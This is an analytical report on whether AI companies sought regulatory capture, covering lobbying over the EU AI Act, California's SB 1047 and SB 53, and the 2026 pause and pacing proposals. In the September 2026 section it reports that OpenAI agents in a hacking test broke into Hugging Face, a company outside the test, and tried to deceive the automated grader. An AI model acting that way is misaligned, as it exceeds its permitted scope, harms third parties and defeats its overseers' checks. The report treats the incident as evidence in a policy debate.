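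A pause would cost the cloud companies less than their ties to AI suggest, at least at first. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, Amazon $110 billion through 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses their machines, according to Alba, Torrence and Day (2026), in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*. The three companies also earn fees for selling Claude to their own customers, and those sales could continue during a halt to training. But the promised payments depend on Anthropic being able to make them. The cloud companies also own shares in AI developers. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in November 2025, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

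Nvidia would lose sales as soon as a pause led developers and cloud companies to cancel or postpone chip orders. It also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies much of the equipment Anthropic is leasing, took on a more direct risk. If Anthropic stopped paying under one $63 billion deal, Broadcom could have to cover as much as $43 billion of the loss, UA.News reports.

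Global markets dipped on Monday 14 September 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google endorsed a possible pause over the weekend. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, attributes the fall to worry about economies that relied on AI for growth. One day's dip is weak evidence of how investors viewed a pause, since markets fall for many reasons. It also cannot show whether investors expected the leading developers to gain at everyone else's expense, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time.

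### Who pays under each kind of rule

The cost falls on different companies depending on whether one developer stops, all of them stop, or they only have to disclose more.

| | One company pauses | Every frontier company pauses | A disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that sells only AI | Loses customers to newer models but still pays for its computers | Keeps many customers, but its bills grow faster than its sales | Pays for reporting and risks bad publicity |
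| A rival with other businesses | Gains customers | Loses growth but can live off its other income | Pays about the same for reporting |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | Gain customers | Catch up if the rule exempts them | Pay nothing if they are below the threshold |
| Cloud companies and chipmakers | Can sell to the rivals instead | Lose new orders and may face unpaid bills | Notice little difference |

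Anthropic has already had a brief version of a one-company halt. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to ensure it complied. The government later lifted the restrictions. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors similar measures could significantly harm its reputation. Its revenue still grew by 45% in the following quarter. That suggests a company can survive a short interruption, though Anthropic could still develop new models during this one, which a pause would prevent.

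The heads of the leading labs have said that they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei took a similar position in February. When Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to go public, it asked for agreement among global peers and a way to enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A company that cared only about profit would insist on those conditions, but so would one that cared only about safety, if it thought less careful rivals would take its place.

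Disclosure costs far less than either kind of pause. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes full effect at the start of 2027, requires it within 72 hours. Neither law's reporting requirement delays a model. Even if compliance cost $50 million a year, the hypothetical figure used earlier for a safety rule, that would be less than 0.1% of what Anthropic must pay for computing in the coming year. A large developer can support a disclosure law without giving up much, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept a pause.

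### Would a universal pause protect the leaders?

David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve those labs' lead. Olson reports that Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was sincere but said that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

The prospectus gives this argument some support. Anthropic has to keep replacing its models because customers move quickly to better ones, and none of the main sellers has stayed ahead for long. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the closed ones, according to the research group Epoch AI, and one from the Chinese company Moonshot costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. A halt that bound everyone would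 give the leaders some relief from this competition, because they could spend less on research, sell the computing power that freed up and earn money from each model for longer.

The opposing argument is that a six-month pause would wipe out the leading American companies' four-month advantage if Chinese developers were free to continue. The American companies would stay ahead only if China joined the pause or the US government kept Chinese models out of the American market. Olson thinks China is unlikely to cooperate with a voluntary slowdown, and says that restrictions on cheap Chinese models might cause many American businesses to revolt.

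Even a pause that covered every country would leave Anthropic without the growth it needs to pay for the computing it has already committed to buy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its spending on computing. Anthropic also sought a valuation of around $1 trillion while its sales were running at about $68 billion a year, and that valuation depends on further growth. It would therefore gain little from keeping its share of a market that had stopped growing. Google could wait much longer, so a long universal pause might do more to protect Google from Anthropic than to protect either company from newcomers.

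A pause would suit the leading companies best if it were short, applied to every competitor and left existing models on sale. The 2023 letter proposed something fairly close to this, but OpenAI, which was clearly ahead at the time, did not take it up, perhaps because the pause would have let everyone else catch up with GPT-4. The Sanders bill would suit the leaders much less, because its pause has no end date and its ban could cover products they already sell.

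## What rules did the companies support and oppose from 2023 to 2025?

Between 2023 and 2025, most of the large AI companies said they wanted some regulation, but most also tried to weaken or stop the binding rules that lawmakers wrote. A company's comments on the text of a bill are better evidence of what it supports than a general call for regulation, which commits it to very little. By the time it comments on a bill, it has a fair idea of what the rule would cost.

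### Altman's licensing agency

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what reforms they would make if they were in charge. Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will want this kind of rule. Altman also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, for instance to see whether they could copy themselves and escape into the outside world. Independent experts would check that the models met the standards.

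When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law should cover, Altman said a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to write, but he preferred one based on dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for small companies, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold. Most start-ups would therefore never have needed a licence, but a start-up trying to match OpenAI would have, as would the developer of an open-weight model above the threshold.

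Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman said it was, but that it also had a benefit because officials would have fewer developers to monitor. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job", and offered to recommend other people. These answers were reasonable, but a company hoping for a small market and a friendly regulator might also have given them.

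Like Altman, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the companies, asked for a new agency. He wanted a cabinet-level body and a safety review before any wide release, as there is for new drugs. So a person could want strict rules without sharing OpenAI's interests. Christina Montgomery of IBM told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed. She argued that existing agencies should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though she accepted that some systems might need a licence.

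Congress created no such agency, and in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 request for licences, because a licence that an agency can refuse or withdraw will sometimes slow a company down. If Altman had wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, he had at least as much reason to want them in 2025, when OpenAI faced more strong rivals. He may have dropped the idea because Congress had not taken it up, or because he had come to think its drawbacks were too great. The 2023 proposal could have been an attempt at capture by strict rules, but it produced no rule and OpenAI did not stick to it.

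In his July 2023 Senate testimony, Dario Amodei divided the dangers of AI into near-, medium- and long-term ones. Abiri (2025) borrowed this division in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to argue against dismantling safety rules. In its summary of the testimony, Anthropic (2024) recalled a warning that AI systems would very likely be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future. Such a warning is an argument for regulation but does not commit a company to any particular rule.

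### Europe's AI Act

European lawmakers were already writing a binding law when Altman testified in Washington. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act would have banned a few uses of AI, imposed strict rules on uses it classed as high-risk and left most others alone. Lawmakers then had to decide what to do about general-purpose models, which customers can use for both harmless and risky purposes.

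OpenAI wanted its models kept out of the E.U.'s high-risk class, which would have brought duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the company's efforts, based on documents TIME obtained from the European Commission. Three OpenAI employees raised the matter in Brussels in June 2022. OpenAI followed with a seven-page paper in September, arguing that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, even though customers might use it for high-risk purposes. The company asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering AI whose output could pass for a person's work. It also wanted exemptions for modest uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

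Lawmakers largely agreed. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Instead, it gave a shorter list of duties to developers of "foundation models", the powerful models on which other companies build applications. These developers would have to assess risks, disclose their use of copyrighted training material and prevent illegal content. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected as soon as anyone suggested making them a legal minimum.

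This lobbying contradicts Altman's public calls for regulation less than TIME's contrast between them suggests. OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before the Senate hearing and before it released ChatGPT. The paper objected to strict duties for every general-purpose model, whereas Altman proposed licences only above a threshold that GPT-3 would probably not have reached. OpenAI also said that officials had asked for its comments. A remark Altman made to reporters in London in May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, is harder to defend. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he later withdrew the threat.

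After Parliament settled its position, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied the national governments that were negotiating the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) draws on papers that the companies sent to those governments. The group obtained the papers through freedom of information requests in Sweden. It campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the companies' own words are better evidence than its commentary.

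Google wanted the EU's AI Act to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Both companies wanted to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, and Meta argued that the Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. Meta also sent governments a 134-page document that set its preferred wording beside the three EU institutions' versions. Meanwhile, Google's chief executive had publicly joined a European commissioner in announcing a voluntary "AI Pact".

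In October 2023 the negotiators considered a top tier for "very capable" models, whose developers would face regular outside vetting, independent audits and a duty to reduce risks. This was the closest European equivalent to what Altman had proposed in Washington. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier and compared it to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. Microsoft accepted that the law should deal with foundation models but wanted it to cover only the most capable ones. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, estimated that the tier would cover about ten developers, including Microsoft. Microsoft's position would have exempted small rivals, which suggests it was not trying to burden them, but it would also have exempted Microsoft's own smaller models.

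Microsoft and Google each proposed some rules for foundation models, but these were much narrower than Parliament's and involved fewer outside checks. The documents therefore don't fully support the conclusion of Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) that the companies called for regulation in public while fiercely resisting "any form of regulation of foundation models" in private.

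Two European start-ups had more influence on the EU's AI Act than their size suggests. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, was a few months old and had 22 employees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had said "we need more regulation" in 2022, while he was France's digital minister. A year later he warned that the Act would in effect prohibit European language models. The German start-up Aleph Alpha told its government that the law should regulate applications but not models, and German ministers adopted this argument. By November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

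The December 2023 deal removed most of the binding obligations that Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models. It kept some transparency rules for all of them and heavier duties for those trained with computing power above a set threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory believed that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded the threshold at the time. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable for us". Parliament approved the law in March 2024. Much of the detail went into a voluntary code of practice, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes continued lobbying over the code.

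In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. But Mistral had its own reason to oppose the rules, because a company of 22 people would have found heavy compliance duties far harder to bear than Microsoft would.

The AI Act is the best candidate from these years for capture by weak rules. Companies asked for specific changes, lawmakers made many of them, and the companies said afterwards that they could accept the law. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned that industry also tried to narrow the law through a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold. Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that lobbying caused the changes, since France and Germany wanted AI companies of their own and might have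 resisted Parliament's rules anyway. The final law put its heaviest duties on the market leader and spared newcomers, which is the reverse of what capture by strict rules would produce.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that contained much of what Altman had asked for. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the model down, assess its risks before release and submit to outside audits, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bill did not require a licence, but it would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also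 have protected whistleblowers and created a state body to oversee developers.

The market leaders' conduct does not support the claim by two investors in start-ups, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, that the bill was a ploy by those leaders to protect themselves from competition. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company had publicly backed the bill. An official list of positions recorded Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, IBM as opposed outright and Meta as having "concerns". Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), which observed that the tech giants' long letters contained little about protecting whistleblowers.

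Meta objected to SB 1047 because of its business of releasing models for anyone to download. A developer cannot shut down those copies or control what people do with them. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to Wiener that the bill required compliance with standards that did not exist and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). According to ThePrint, Meta also warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that its requirements were premature and duplicated federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

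OpenAI came out against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological and nuclear dangers were matters of national security and because a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation. It also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It said states could still legislate on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, since OpenAI did not dispute any of the duties that the bill placed on developers, although it did object to state agencies enforcing rules on weapons of mass destruction.

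OpenAI's preference for federal law is consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he asked Congress for a federal agency. But the federal measures OpenAI listed in its letter were much weaker than anything Altman had proposed. It had endorsed bills to give the government's AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, to widen access to research computing and to pay for AI education. None of these would have required OpenAI to get a licence, pass a test or be audited. The company had proposed all three requirements to the Senate fifteen months earlier. It now opposed a bill that included audits and risk assessments, and it did not ask for any of the three at federal level instead.

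In a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic said it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if lawmakers accepted all its amendments. The amendments mainly sought to replace enforcement before any harm with liability afterwards. Each developer would publish a safety protocol and decide what to put in it. The state could act if the developer had no protocol or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

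Anthropic justified this approach by citing its own experience. Senior staff had spent months writing the company's protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company therefore expected state officials who had never built such models to get detailed standards wrong.

Lawmakers amended the bill in mid-August, and Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the company's own version.

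| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | What the August text did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished it but gave some of its powers to another state agency |
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Narrowed it, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Link liability after a catastrophe to the quality of the protocol | Made the link |
| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Kept them |
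| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Kept a deadline that Anthropic thought too short |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Kept protection that Anthropic thought too broad |

Several of these requests would have helped Anthropic or its partners. Google and Amazon, which had both invested in Anthropic, would have had to carry out the customer checks. Anthropic also wanted to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which it said was unrelated to catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have had to do little to comply with a law requiring every developer to have a safety protocol, since it already had one, though so did OpenAI and Google.

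Other requests don't fit a plan to shut out competitors. Anthropic suggested letting a state agency raise the threshold for coverage over time, so that the law would apply to fewer developers. It also proposed a high bar for counting a company that adapted someone else's model as a developer. A company that only wanted weak rules would have had no reason to argue, as Anthropic did, that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe even if someone else had caused it by misusing the model.

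Amodei signed the August letter on the same day that OpenAI sent its own. In Anthropic's letter, the company concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden. It agreed that national security might in theory be a federal matter but doubted that Congress would act in time. Congress had passed no comparable law by the end of 2025.

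Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California needed safety protocols before a catastrophe happened, but said the bill was not based on enough evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The episode would be capture by weak rules if the industry's lobbying brought about the veto and the bill would have done more good than harm, but neither is easy to show. Nancy Pelosi and other California members of Congress had also urged a veto, and even Anthropic, which wanted a law, thought the original text misguided. Capture by strict rules is much easier to rule out, because the companies that the bill was supposed to protect had mostly opposed it.

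### The argument from China

By 2025 the companies' arguments in Washington had shifted from safety towards competition with China. In March OpenAI and Google sent the White House advice for its AI Action Plan. As Abiri notes, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said the outcome of a global competition would depend on policy decisions. Meta and IBM had argued similarly in 2024 when they campaigned against strict safety rules.

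Abiri argues that companies use talk of a race with China to push for deregulation, and that this argument fails even if the goal is to win the race. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gave up safety rules to gain speed would not keep its lead for long. But a company could sincerely fear both Chinese dominance and dangerous AI, and the two fears lead to different requests. A company worried about China might ask for fewer rules at home, which could result in capture by weak rules, or it might ask the government to keep out Chinese models, which would protect it from cheap competitors much as a licensing system would.

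On 22 May 2025, two weeks after Altman's second appearance, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban would have preempted state safety laws without putting a comparable federal law in their place, but it did not become law.

OpenAI had complained about a patchwork of state laws, which gave it a reason to welcome the proposed ban on them. But its 2024 letter asked for federal rules to replace state rules, and the ban would have left developers with neither. If the ban had passed and the companies were shown to be behind it, the argument that they had captured regulation by keeping rules weak would have been stronger than it is for anything California did.

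### Disclosure laws in California and New York

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach, and Wiener used their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53. It required large developers to publish a safety protocol and, with each new model, a report on its risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "light-touch approach" in its July 2025 analysis. The bill set no standard for the protocols to meet. It prohibited false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protected whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The committee proposed additions, including yearly outside audits from 2030 and an exemption for developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

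SB 53 closely resembled what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier. Developers would write their own protocols, the state would punish dishonesty, and no new agency would set standards. The deadline for reporting incidents was 15 days, which Anthropic had suggested in place of 72 hours. However, the bill's whistleblower protections covered contractors, whom Anthropic had wanted to leave out.

The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic shaped the bill. Three advocacy groups sponsored it (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action), and the recommendations came from the governor's experts. Most industry bodies objected to the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. A company can fight a bill through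 a trade group without signing a letter of its own, so a silent company is not necessarily neutral.

SB 53 also lacked liability or another hard incentive for developers to write strong protocols, which Anthropic had called essential. In August 2024 the company told Newsom that transparency alone was not enough, because a developer could publish a very weak protocol and face only public disapproval. The July 2025 version of SB 53 penalised developers who broke its disclosure rules, but it did not tie a developer's liability for a catastrophe to its protocol, as SB 1047 would have done.

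California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, and Newsom signed a later version in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, the other state law on frontier developers from this period, includes a 72-hour deadline. Anthropic had told California that the same deadline was more likely to distract people dealing with an emergency than to help them.

SB 53 was clearly better for the developers than SB 1047. The industry's campaign against the first bill probably made the second less strict, because Wiener knew what had happened to the stricter version. That fits Carpenter and Moss's milder kind of capture, in which the rule still does some good, but it would also fit a legislature that had listened to reasonable criticism. Whether it was capture depends on whether the dropped requirements would have made anyone safer.

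### Did support for regulation survive a binding bill?

Most of the companies did not support costly regulation when lawmakers proposed it. OpenAI gave up its own licensing proposal and opposed a bill that was milder in some respects. Google and Microsoft accepted limited rules in Europe and then objected to SB 1047. IBM and Meta are harder to accuse of inconsistency, because they had never asked for strict rules on models. Anthropic came closest to supporting a costly bill, but only after lawmakers had removed some of the parts it most disliked.

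Companies most readily accepted rules that required them to publish safety plans they had already written. They were much more likely to oppose rules that would have given officials or outside experts the power to judge those plans. This evidence suggests that, at least up to 2025, regulatory capture that produces weak rules is a more serious worry than capture that produces strict ones.

| Company | General position | EU AI Act, 2022–23 | SB 1047, 2024 |
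|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proposed a licensing agency in 2023; by 2025 wanted regulation that "does not slow us down" | Asked to keep its models out of the high-risk class | Opposed it and preferred federal rules |
| Anthropic | Warned the Senate of catastrophic harm | – | Sought major amendments, then thought the benefits likely exceeded the costs |
| Google | Backed a voluntary pact in Europe | Wanted narrower rules and no top tier | Opposed it unless amended |
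| Microsoft | Preferred rules on uses of AI | Accepted rules for the most capable models, without independent experts | Wrote to lawmakers with objections |
| Meta | Said that Congress should engage with AI | Sent 134 pages of suggested changes | Expressed "significant concerns" |
| IBM | Wanted rules on uses and no new agency | Praised its focus on uses | Opposed it |
| Mistral | Its adviser had called for more regulation while a minister | Lobbied for lighter duties on models | – |
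| Outcome | Congress created no licensing agency | Became law with fewer duties than Parliament wanted | Vetoed |

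## Were the 2026 calls to slow AI development a bid for capture?

In 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked for much more than disclosure laws, including a government power to block their models and a limit on how fast they could improve them. Congress has enacted none of these proposals, so they are at most an attempt at capture so far. One way to judge whether they were such an attempt is to compare what each leader wanted governments to impose on the whole industry with what each promised to do even if governments didn't act.

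### A power to block unsafe models

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of any model that presented an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report incidents promptly. President Trump's executive order on AI did not make such testing mandatory, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted to go further.

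Anthropic had changed its position considerably since 2024, when it asked California to limit enforcement before any harm had happened. Amodei said that nobody could tell at that time exactly what form the risks would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had since shown what form the risks took in cybersecurity. The timing of the change fits his explanation, but it also fits one a critic could offer, which is that Anthropic had become rich enough to afford to comply with almost any testing rule.

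Amodei wanted the blocking power limited to the four dangers and protected against political favouritism. A company that expected to control its regulator would have less need for such limits, but Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration and so had an obvious reason to want them. The June essay committed Anthropic to spending money on its policy proposals, but not to holding back a model.

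A group of 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published their letter on pacing on 28 July. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which required no sacrifice from them. Meta's chief scientist signed, but two months later Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, so the letter is poor evidence of a common corporate strategy.

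### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The argument became more urgent on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July, during an internal test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and had then tried to deceive the automated grader. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

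Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI had switched off the agents' usual safeguards for the test, and that Amodei did not explain how he got from that incident to his forecast. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but the agents attacked a real company that was not part of the test, which is a reason for concern even if the botnet he forecast never appears.

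Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier AI company gives outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
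3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step bound Anthropic, which committed to it immediately and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the other two. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that the companies could agree on limits, and he set out four levels of possible cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. At the same time, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), both of which would hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

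Amodei wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This gives the critics some support, because it is close to what they suspect the leading companies want. But anyone trying to persuade competitors to slow down together would have to tell them much the same thing.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and Hassabis expressed support, but only Altman made a commitment. In a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, though he did not promise to slow down.

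OpenAI's policy had already shifted. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan newsletter piece that treats the whole episode as capture, quotes an essay of 9 September by Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Lehane called for mandatory national safety regulation and supported four pending California bills. He also wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." The remark shows that OpenAI saw public alarm as a chance to get legislation, as most campaigners would. Its support for state bills as well as a national law is harder to explain, because it had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, or decided that regulation was coming and that it had better help write it.

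On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for shared national and international standards. In it, OpenAI listed "building an automated AI researcher", the development that had alarmed Amodei, among its main goals, but said it wanted people to remain part of the process.

### The White House Accord

President Trump had by then called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler would reply that industry leaders seek regulation their companies can survive. China's state-run Global Times also criticised the essay, calling it a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

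On 29 September the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police". They wrote on 2 December that there had been no new laws and "no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay.

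If any part of the episode resembles capture, it is more likely the Accord than the essays, and it would be capture by weak rules. The Accord lets the companies tell the public that someone is supervising them, while leaving the supervision largely to them. Olney expected much the same of the railway commission in 1892. But the companies can hardly be blamed for all of the Accord's weakness, since the president had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier and may have offered nothing stronger. Amodei also kept asking for a law after he had the Accord, which he would have had little reason to do if its purpose was to prevent one.

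### The two essays of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible federal law. It would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and it rests on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a frontier model's risks when it starts training the model and when it starts using it internally, as well as before release. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
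2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier companies would have to accept them.
4. **A speed limit.** A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.
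5. **Pacing.** An agency could stop the training or deployment of a model that had reached a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

In June Amodei wanted a power to block deployment. By November he also wanted a power to block training, although a company loses much more from halting its training than from releasing one product late.

He also argued against two benefits that a company seeking favourable rules might want. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The law could still favour large developers in other ways, depending on where it sets its thresholds.

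Anthropic also announced delays of its own. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, back by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. It also began a trial in which it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next generation, though it could use the model for safety research in the meantime. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* points out that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommended. He was asking for a law that would make every company wait four to six times as long.

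On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

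OpenAI's plan is much weaker than Anthropic's as a set of rules. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan relies on agreement between the labs and gives governments no specific role. Altman and Brockman did not name a verifier, a penalty or the level of the first limit. They proposed to set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures using its own private code as the test text, so outsiders cannot check them. An industry standard based on one company's measure could favour that company, although Amodei welcomed the proposed measure as a step towards a shared one.

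| Text | What the author wanted for the industry | What the author's company took on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June essay | Mandatory tests and a power to block releases | Money for policy proposals | No federal law |
| Staff letter, July | Government help in developing tools for pacing | Nothing | The idea passed into the later essays |
| Amodei's September essay | Embedded evaluators, agreed limits, talks with China | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators at work in Anthropic; OpenAI promised the same |
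| White House Accord, September | Voluntary safety commitments | The same commitments as the other signatories | In force, but voluntary |
| Amodei's November essay | A law based on five principles | A training delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait | No federal law |
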